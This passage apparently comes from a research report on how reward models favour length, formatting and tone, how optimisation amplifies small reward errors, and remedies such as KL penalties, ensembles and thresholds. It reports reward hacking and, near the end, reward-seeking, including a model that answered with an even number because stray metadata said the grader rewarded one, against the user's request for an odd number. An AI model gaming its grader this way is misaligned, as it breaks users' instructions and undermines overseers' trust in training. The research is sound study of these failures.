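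An invented example shows how little a reward model gains by learning to account for word limits. In 960 of 1,000 comparisons, no word limit matters, and the longer answer wins 60% of the time. In the other 40, only the shorter answer keeps to a word limit, and it wins 90% of the time. A reward model that always picks the longer answer picks the winner 580 times. One that also accounts for word limits does so 612 times.

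Training does push towards the better model, but the improvement is only three percentage points. To get it, the reward model has to find the length limit in the prompt, estimate the length of each answer and compare it with the limit. Training can easily miss such a small gain when labels are as noisy as InstructGPT's, where two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If the reward model never learns the rule, it will keep favouring the longer answer in the 40 cases where labellers almost always chose the shorter one.

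### How much of the reward is length?

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots length against reward for 4,000 answers, scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" comparisons. Longer answers tended to get higher scores, but the plot mixes different prompts, some of which need longer answers than others.

Singhal and colleagues did the founding study of the problem, following length from the labels through the reward model to the tuned policy. They used three sets of comparisons with very different labels:

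- **WebGPT** has 19,600 examples, in which people judged long answers to open-ended questions.
- **Stack** has 100,000 pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, here on technical topics. The answer with more upvotes counts as the winner.
- **RLCD** has 40,000 pairs of chat replies. A model wrote both, with added instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the loser, so nobody judged the pairs.

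For each set, they trained a reward model and then used PPO to tune a Llama model with seven billion parameters against it. The correlations in the table compare eight answers to the same prompt, which avoids the problem with the scatter plot. The win rates come from simulated annotators, who compared the tuned model with the model before tuning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer wins in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
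| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens, before → after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Accuracy after balancing by length | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
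| Correlation after balancing by length | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the preference label 55.7% of the time, while the trained reward model matched it 61.5% of the time. Although the labels only slightly favoured longer answers, length became a dominant feature of the reward, and the model's scores rose and fell closely with it.

To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide. They compared the average reward in each bucket before and after PPO, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. This average excludes any gain from a shift towards longer answers. On WebGPT, the total reward rose by 0.82 points, but the gain within buckets was 0.02, or 2% of the total.

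The estimate that only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT was not due to length is not very reliable, because PPO more than doubled the length of the answers and few length buckets held answers from both before and after training. Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average answer at 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15.1%, so length still accounted for about 85% of the gain.

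Stack did much better, with more than half of its gain coming from features other than length. The team suggests two reasons. Stack answers were already close to the length limit when training began, so they had little room to grow, and the quality of answers to technical questions may depend less on length.

The next experiment threw out the learned reward altogether. The replacement scored an answer on its length alone:

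reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The length rule scores an answer only by how its length compares with a target, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. On WebGPT, the model tuned with this rule won 56% of comparisons against the model before tuning, while the one tuned with the learned reward won 58%. With 500 test prompts, that two-point gap is within sampling error. On the other two datasets, the length rule did better by one point.

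The details suggest that the annotators were not simply favouring longer answers. The length-only model averaged 118 tokens on WebGPT, about half as many as the model tuned on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but had a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only run increased the average to 167 tokens but lowered the win rate to 53%.

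They hypothesise that the KL penalty strongly discouraged padding and repetition because the starting model rarely wrote that way. The way to lengthen answers with the least penalty was then to make them more descriptive. If so, a reward that measures only length can still improve answers somewhat. But a win rate of 58% is then no evidence that the learned reward taught the model anything that a reward for length alone could not. The simulated annotators also favour longer answers, which further complicates the interpretation. A later section discusses such judges.

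#### Balancing the data

If reward models favour long answers because the labels do, balancing the labels should fix the problem. Singhal and colleagues dropped comparisons until, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. On WebGPT this eliminated the correlation with length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The longer answer had won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, and balancing them doesn't have to discard much more than a tenth of the data, so a smaller training set probably isn't the main reason for the drop. More likely, the WebGPT reward model had mostly learned to favour length.

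The other two datasets show that this outcome isn't inevitable. On Stack, the balanced reward model kept an accuracy of 61.9%, and its scores had almost no correlation with length. Tuning against it gave answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and these answers beat those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. So preference tuning can produce better and shorter answers when the labels contain other cues a reward model can learn. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, which stayed at 0.62.

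To find out why the preference for length persists, the team recorded how much higher the reward model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one in each pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned little from them. The pairs it ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones in which the longer answer had won, while those it ranked confidently but wrongly were overwhelmingly ones in which the shorter answer had won. The model may therefore learn to favour length from a small group of easy examples and learn almost nothing from the hard ones.

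Singhal and colleagues say that it can be legitimate to optimise for length, since a longer answer may be more informative. But they were concerned that PPO struggled to raise the reward in any other way.

#### Newer reward models can overcorrect

Those experiments used a model from early 2023, and developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for wordiness. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, where an answer's length can vary without changing whether it is right. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a concise correct one and a verbose correct one, averaging 184, 171 and 477 words. A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

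An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small network, was no better than chance at picking the concise correct answer. It picked the verbose correct answer much more often, so it was evidently responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Whether rewards rise or fall with length also depends on the prompts. On the broader prompts of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, rewards still rose with length for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest newer models. The correlation was 0.267, compared with 0.611 for the DeBERTa model. Some of this correlation may be justified, because longer answers to those prompts may be better.

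Penalising length on every prompt doesn't train a reward model to follow word limits, because a fixed preference for short answers ignores the requested length just as a fixed preference for long ones does. The penalty might help the model rank the 31-word explanation of inflation correctly, but it would also favour "Inflation is when things inflate" and count against a 500-word answer that a user had asked for.

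### Lists, bold text and emoji

Researchers first studied length, the easiest surface feature to measure. Zhang and colleagues extended the work to formatting. For each pattern, such as bold text, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with only that pattern removed. An unbiased scorer should choose the formatted version about 50% of the time.

| Formatted version wins | Bold | List | Emoji |
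|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

Six of the seven scorers strongly favoured bold text. They differed on emoji, which suggests that the bias depends on the particular training labels and isn't inherent to reward models. The formatting FsfairX favoured mostly matched the imbalances in its training data, which fits this explanation. Developers also use GPT-4 in place of people to label training pairs. GPT-4 favoured emoji and links, which human voters did not, so AI labels can pass on preferences that didn't come from human labellers. *Following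 Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) predicts that both human and AI labels can likewise pass on a preference for longer answers.

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text shrank, but its preference for lists grew from 68.5% to 84%. Correcting some biases evidently doesn't protect a reward model against the ones its developers didn't target.

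ArmoRM, which scores several named qualities before combining them, was nearly neutral on lists and emoji. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that winning and losing answers differed less in formatting in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, than in data with a single overall judgement. Rating qualities separately seems to reduce the influence of formatting, although ArmoRM's 98% for bold shows that it does not do so consistently.

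A few labels can be enough to bias a reward model toward formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing bold text or lists from a training set, then mixed in a few pairs in which the formatted answer won. With no such pairs, the reward model chose the list version 51% of the time. That rose to 71.5% when list pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. At the same 0.7% share, the rate of choosing bold answers rose from 57.5% to 88%.

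These few pairs have such a strong effect because the two answers differ only in their formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. In an ordinary comparison, the answers differ in many ways, and any of them could explain it. The same approach should work for teaching constraints. A few hundred pairs of equally good answers, one just inside a word limit and the other just outside, might teach a reward model more about limits than thousands of ordinary comparisons. However, learning to compare a length with a limit in the prompt is harder than learning to spot an asterisk, so it would probably take more pairs.

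These biases make preference labels a more plausible cause of the shrinking answers in the previous section, though they don't rule out supervised examples.

Reward models are also biased by tone. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. The models therefore give lower scores to tentative answers, even when the user has asked for that tone.

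### Do reward models notice a broken constraint?

A bias towards long answers would matter little to a user who set a word limit if reward models reliably marked down answers that broke it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models prefer answers that follow explicit constraints. They added a constraint that code can check, such as "Answer without the letter u", to each of 160 prompts written by real users. Each prompt came with four answers, only one of which met the constraint, and the team checked by hand that meeting it hadn't made that answer worse in other ways. A reward model passes if it gives the compliant answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

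The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, passed 66.3% of the time, and many leading reward models scored between 35% and 50%. General chat models used as judges also failed often. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% and Claude Opus 4 scored 41.9%.

Another part of the benchmark, Focus, tests whether a reward model can distinguish an answer that addresses the request from three that stray from it. The same Skywork model scored 98.4% on this part. Reward models are thus much better at judging whether an answer does the task than whether it does so in the way the user specified.

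Each prompt in RewardBench 2 has one unusual constraint, while real prompts often have several ordinary constraints. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a test with three to five constraints per instruction, in which the reward model chooses between two answers, one that meets every constraint and one that breaks some. But algorithms such as GRPO compare a whole group of answers, most of them partly right, so a reward model has to rank them all.

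Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested this with 842 instructions averaging 5.4 constraints and about seven answers each. Code or human annotators marked every constraint as met or broken. An answer ranked above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. All the answers to an instruction came from the same model, and annotators removed pairs in which the less compliant answer was better written, so there are few good reasons for a reward model to rank the remaining pairs wrongly.

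The scores are Kendall correlations, for which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation to the right one. Three reward models appear in both benchmarks:

| | Focus | One constraint (25% by chance) | Ranking with several constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 66.3% | 0.133 |
| LMUnit-Qwen-2.5-72B | 96.8% | 54.4% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 86.5% | 41.9% | 0.124 |

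No dedicated reward model reached a correlation of 0.2. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.133 means ordering about 57% of pairs correctly. The Skywork model's correlation fell to 0.039, close to random, when the constraints were in a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message).

Length bias can't account for these scores, because Wen and colleagues checked that the better answers weren't systematically longer or shorter. The task is possible, but dedicated reward models make little use of the information in the text. Gemini-3-Flash, a general model prompted to compare answers in pairs, reached 0.513. Gemini-3-Pro reached 0.609 when it received a checklist and judged each constraint separately, and people working the same way reached 0.755.

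The judges that worked from checklists did best on numerical and format constraints, and worst on style and on constraints that depend on a social situation. This makes it hard to divide the checking neatly between models and code, because the constraints that models judge best are largely the ones that code can already check.

### A verbal habit traced to a reward

Outsiders can rarely trace a quirk in a chatbot's writing to the reward that caused it, because developers keep their rewards private. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an exception. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The creatures appeared mostly in metaphors, and GPT-5.4 mentioned them even more often.

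The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose at the time and whose instructions called for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the versions with goblins or gremlins higher. The reward favoured one narrow way of being playful, though instructions to be playful would explain some whimsy.

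The reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred, and adds that later training can strengthen it because developers reuse a model's own answers as supervised examples. The parallel rise is not conclusive evidence of transfer, and the account doesn't report a training run without the reward. But a search of the supervised data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

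A reward for following one style instruction had therefore changed the style of answers for people who never gave that instruction. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the same habit, so OpenAI resorted to adding an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

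## What optimisation does with an imperfect reward, and how it can be limited

A reward model that slightly overrates long answers does little harm when it only scores text, but it does more harm when training searches for the highest-scoring answers. A few lines of algebra show how much a small error in the reward can change a model's answers during training.

### How a small length bias grows

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to the reference policy times e^(r/β), as explained in the first section. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of *b* for every token, and nothing else in it depends on length. The bonus then multiplies the unnormalised probability of an answer of *L* tokens by e^(b·L/β).

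Suppose also that the lengths of the reference policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *s*². After full optimisation, the probability of length *L* is proportional to

e^(−(L − m)²/(2s²)) · e^(b·L/β)

Completing the square in the exponent gives another normal distribution, with the same variance and a new mean:

mean length = m + b·s²/β

With invented values of s = 100, b = 0.001 and β = 0.05, the increase is 0.001 × 10,000 / 0.05 = 200 tokens. A model that averaged 300 tokens would average 500.

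The bonus behind this increase is very small. An answer that is 100 tokens longer than another gets 0.1 more reward, which gives it a 52.5% chance of winning in the Bradley-Terry model. Someone checking the reward model's choices one pair at a time would hardly notice the bias.

Halving β doubles the increase. The spread of lengths, s, has an even larger effect, because optimisation can only select from what the model already writes. If s were 20 instead of 100, the same bonus would add 8 tokens.

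Real training runs follow the formula only roughly. In the WebGPT experiment by Singhal and colleagues, tripling the KL penalty cut the increase in average length from 130 tokens to 20, whereas the formula predicts an increase of about 43. Real lengths aren't normally distributed, and training usually stops before reaching the optimum.

GRPO can make the size of the bonus almost irrelevant, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. Suppose four equally good answers score 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 purely because of their lengths. The longest gets an advantage of +1.34. It would get the same advantage if the scores were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. A weak bias therefore has a strong effect on prompts where the answers hardly differ in quality.

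The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. In each batch, the behaviour's log-weight grows by the product of a learning constant, the share of answers that show it, and the average advantage of those answers. Advantages are relative to the group, so a behaviour that nearly every answer shows has little advantage. The log-weight of a favoured behaviour therefore grows about 25 times faster when half the answers show it than when one in a hundred does.

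The Beam team could more accurately predict how common a behaviour would become by combining its frequency after supervised tuning with its advantage under the reward. Both training stages may therefore contribute to the shrinking answers described earlier. Supervised tuning could make a habit common enough to spread, and the reward could then make it dominant.

### A length bonus against a word limit

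The same algebra applies to a prompt that asks for a short answer. Suppose the reference policy complies half the time, the reward model gives 0.2 points for complying, and non-compliant answers are 300 tokens longer. At 0.001 points per token, the extra length adds 0.3 points, so non-compliant answers score 0.1 higher. Dividing this difference by β = 0.05 gives 2, so full optimisation multiplies the odds of non-compliance by e², or about 7.4, and compliance falls from 50% to 12%.

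The reward model in this example gives a bonus for keeping to the word limit, but training still removes most of the compliance because the length bonus is slightly larger. A test that showed only that the reward model scores obedient answers higher than others of equal length would miss this problem.

The outcome depends on both the reward for obeying and the strength of the KL penalty:

| Compliance after full optimisation | β = 0.5 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
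|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying earns 0.2 | 45% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Obeying earns 0.4 | 55% | 88% | 99.3% |

A strong penalty keeps compliance close to the model's initial 50%. Compliance can rise above that level only if obeying earns more than the 0.3 points for extra length. In that case, a weaker penalty helps, because optimisation amplifies whichever answer has the higher reward.

### Overoptimisation curves

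A real reward model has many unknown errors, rather than the single known one in the length example, and tracking their combined effect would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using the six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, instead of people, as the true standard of quality. They called its score the gold reward.

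The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a language model against each proxy. They could then compute the gold score at any point during the optimisation.

The experiments used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, with no training of the policy. With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing.

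Simple formulas fit the gold score well. They use *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With *a* and *c* as fitted coefficients, they are

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − c·d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − c·log d)

In both, *a* drives the early improvement and *c* drives the later decline. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning points:

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
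|---|---|---|
| Gold score peaks at | d = a/(2c) | d = e^(a/c − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4c) | c · e^(a/c − 1) |
| Whole gain lost at | 4 times the peak's KL | about 7.4 times the peak's KL |

If a = 1 and c = 0.25 for best-of-n, for example, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is a KL of 4 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Because the KL of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching this peak means picking the best of about 148 answers. Losing the whole gain would take a KL of 16, or about 24 million answers per prompt, which is too many to sample in practice. PPO has no such built-in limit. With a = 1 and c = 0.5, its gold score peaks at a KL of 7.4 and is back to zero at 55.

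Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and its predictions then held for n up to 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller *c*, so their gold scores fell less. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL. That last result comes from only two policy sizes.

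#### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, with quality and noise both normally distributed and equally variable. On average, half of any gain in the proxy then comes from noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising.

Quality drops only if the proxy's errors get worse as optimisation changes the policy. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. In related experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

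In the word-limit example, by contrast, the reward model ranks the answers wrongly from the beginning, so compliance falls from the first step instead of rising to a peak first. An overoptimisation curve that averages over all prompts can easily look healthy while compliance steadily worsens. If the answers to the 96% of prompts without a length limit improve by 0.1 points and those to the 4% with one worsen by 0.5, the average still rises by 0.076.

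The gold model also has faults. It was trained on InstructGPT's human rankings, so if it overrates length, padding will count as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it trains directly on comparisons. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each combination of model size and method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset.

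Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference policy. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when tuned with IPO.

IPO's advantage probably comes from its loss function. DPO's loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap and rises if the model overshoots it. Raheja and Pochhi add that DPO satisfies its KL constraint only at the exact optimum, so nothing actively keeps the policy close to the reference model before it gets there.

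The PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well. There is good evidence for the rise and fall, but not for its exact formula.

The results on length are more worrying. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone was a better predictor of which answers DPO had made more likely when models were small or runs were kept close to the reference policy. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight constraint relies on the simplest features in the data. On that account, tightening the KL penalty would shorten the answers but make length a larger share of what the model learned.

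A version of DPO that corrects for length won more often once the comparison took length into account, but it did worse than ordinary DPO when the model stayed close to its starting point. Its win rate still peaked and then fell, so training evidently exploited other features besides length.

### How far the preference data can support optimisation

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, answers have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a policy picks answers using what M comparisons have revealed. The average gain can't exceed

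σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL budget and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula comes from the fact that the best of N random draws exceeds the average by roughly σ·√(2·log N). A KL budget of K lets the policy pick from about e^K answers. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and any selection beyond those is guesswork.

The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 extra nats. Increasing it 500-fold, say from 600 to 300,000, would raise the ceiling by about 37% if every answer were relevant to every prompt.

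To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The comparisons came from 1,000 real prompts, and they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, the predicted square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M.

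The 99.2% figure supports the exact rule less strongly than it appears to, because plain log M reached 99.0% on the same data. The difference between the two was slightly clearer with the larger proxies. The experiment does show that returns diminish very quickly.

The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates KL-penalised training, without training a policy. The value of *p* is also unknown for real prompts, so the theory can be used to adjust a KL budget as the data grow but not to set the first one. For rare constraints, the relevant M is presumably much smaller than the whole dataset. A reward model's 300,000 training comparisons may include only a few hundred in which a word limit decided the outcome.

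### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimisation, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues it had no benefit over stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalised runs had a higher proxy score there, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and real quality. The team warns that other training settings might change this result. They turned the penalty off for all their other PPO runs.

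The penalty also does little to stop a model from ignoring length limits, because it measures the average change in the model's outputs rather than compliance. In the example above, compliance fell from 50% to 12%. If the model otherwise wrote each kind of answer as before, that change amounts to a divergence of 0.33 nats on the affected prompts. If these make up 4% of all prompts, the change adds only 0.013 nats to the average, which may rise by several nats over a whole run.

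A KL penalty also discourages harmless changes. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. They also found that PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

Early stopping takes less work, since it only requires choosing which saved version of the model to keep. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy reward keeps rising. In the DPO experiments, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy on preference pairs predicted its win rate once model size was taken into account. Developers need a separate outside measurement, usually fresh human judgements, for each type of constraint they care about. If a model's compliance with brevity instructions falls from the start,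 the best stopping point for brevity is before training begins, which would lose every other improvement.

A third option is to pause training, collect new comparisons of the current model's answers, and retrain the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds this way would add c·d·log k to the final gold score. In the PPO illustration, where the gold score peaked at 1.36, four rounds covering the same total distance would raise it to about 3.2.

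That calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become too short. New comparisons also correct only the errors that labellers notice. If labellers keep choosing long answers for the wrong reasons, the model will learn the same preference again in each round.

### Combining several reward models

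Another approach is to make the reward harder to exploit. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points and score each answer with all of them. They can then use the average score or, more cautiously, either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

Suppose five reward models give a strange answer scores of 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is still fairly high at 1.2, but the lowest score is only 0.1. A policy trained on the lowest score therefore gets little reward for similar answers. This protects against errors that arise when a policy produces unfamiliar text, where the reward models tend to disagree.

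Taking the lowest score from five reward models does not correct an error that all five share. If each model gives an extra 0.3 points to an answer with 300 unnecessary tokens, the lowest score also rises by 0.3. Models trained on the same comparisons will often share errors. A bias towards length is a likely example, because nearly every preference dataset rewards longer answers.

Ensembles reduce overoptimisation in the gold-reward set-up, including when a quarter of the labels are wrong, but they don't stop it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one.

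Weight averaging avoids the need to run several reward models on each response. In WARM (weight-averaged reward models), developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, then average their parameters into a single model. In a simple linear case, if each model's bonus per token is a shared 0.001 plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.001, averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the error to about 0.00045 but leaves the shared 0.001 unchanged. The merged model also gives only one score, so developers lose the disagreement between models that a cautious ensemble uses as a warning.

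Both methods are sensible protection against chance errors from a single training run. They address the smaller part of the problem for the failures in this report, because the length bonus comes mainly from the labels and from how reward models learn, and the copies share both.

### Thresholds instead of a single sum

In constrained RLHF, developers score different qualities separately. They might, for example, maximise response quality while requiring compliance to stay above a threshold. During training, the weight on compliance increases when the policy falls below the threshold and decreases when it is above it.

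In the brevity example, a threshold of 90% compliance requires odds of 9 to 1 in favour of obeying. With β at 0.05, the reward for obeying must then exceed the reward for extra length by 0.05 × log 9, or 0.11 points. The adjustable weight would rise until the reward for obeying was about 0.41 points instead of 0.2. Its advantage over a fixed weight is that nobody has to know the size of the length bonus in advance.

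Developers can also limit overoptimisation with thresholds. If answers stop improving once a helpfulness score passes some value, developers can set the threshold there, so that higher scores earn no extra reward. To find that value, they need the same outside measurement as for early stopping, and they have to repeat it for each score. The thresholds may also interact, since a policy that writes shorter answers might need a different threshold for helpfulness.

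The guarantee covers only what the compliance score measures, so the quality score still has to rule out empty answers such as "Inflation is when things inflate". A threshold on average compliance can also hide uneven results. A policy could reach 90% overall by meeting every format constraint while breaking most word limits.

### Discarding what bad answers taught

Subtracting points for bad answers that a program or an AI judge detects can teach the policy to produce bad answers the detector misses. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tried an alternative called GRAFT. When a monitor flags an answer as a reward hack, the model still trains on it, but the update changes only a designated set of extra parameters, which the developers delete after training.

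Deleting these parameters could remove even hacks that the monitor had failed to detect. A plausible reason is that undetected hacks rely on the same parameters as similar hacks that were detected. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. It is also unclear what a monitor for verbosity should flag, because a long answer is a hack only if the length adds nothing or breaks an instruction.

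### Models that learn what the grader wants

The process described so far works even if the policy has no representation of the reward. Padded answers score well, so training makes them more likely. A capable model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. Researchers call this reward-seeking.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a late training version of an OpenAI model. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

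To measure how strongly a model favours graders' preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, researchers fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that graders rewarded a certain coding style and that users (or OpenAI's leadership) preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then measured how much more often the first copy used that style than the second. This difference is large and positive if the model follows the graders' preferences.

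The difference tended to grow over a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, but it stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities against each other. As a check, the team applied the method to an open model before and after it was deliberately trained to exploit its rewards, and the average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The method therefore seems to measure something real, although the o3 trend comes from a single run.

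*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported that the effect did not appear in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on program-checked rewards. This was a small project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards isn't enough by itself to produce reward-seeking.

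*Physics of RL*, a post built around a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model is trained on ten kinds of task, a shortcut that works on only one kind gains weight in a tenth of the batches, whereas working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all of them. With varied enough training, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

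*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to allow quantitative tests of arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

If varied training does favour reward-seeking, that complicates the usual remedy for overfitting to a few constraints, which is to train on many more. Predicting what the checker tests helps with every constraint, whereas a skill like counting words helps only with word limits. A model that learned this could keep to 50 words whenever it predicted a check and write 120 when it didn't. The experiments on reward-seeking used coding styles and honesty tests, so they don't show whether this happens with length or tone.

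## Why win rates from AI judges can hide the failure

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers mostly rely on an AI judge to show when answers have stopped improving. If the judge shares the reward model's biases, its scores can keep rising while the chat model pads its answers and ignores word limits.

### How three benchmarks produce a score

**AlpacaEval** has 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chat model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo reads the two answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

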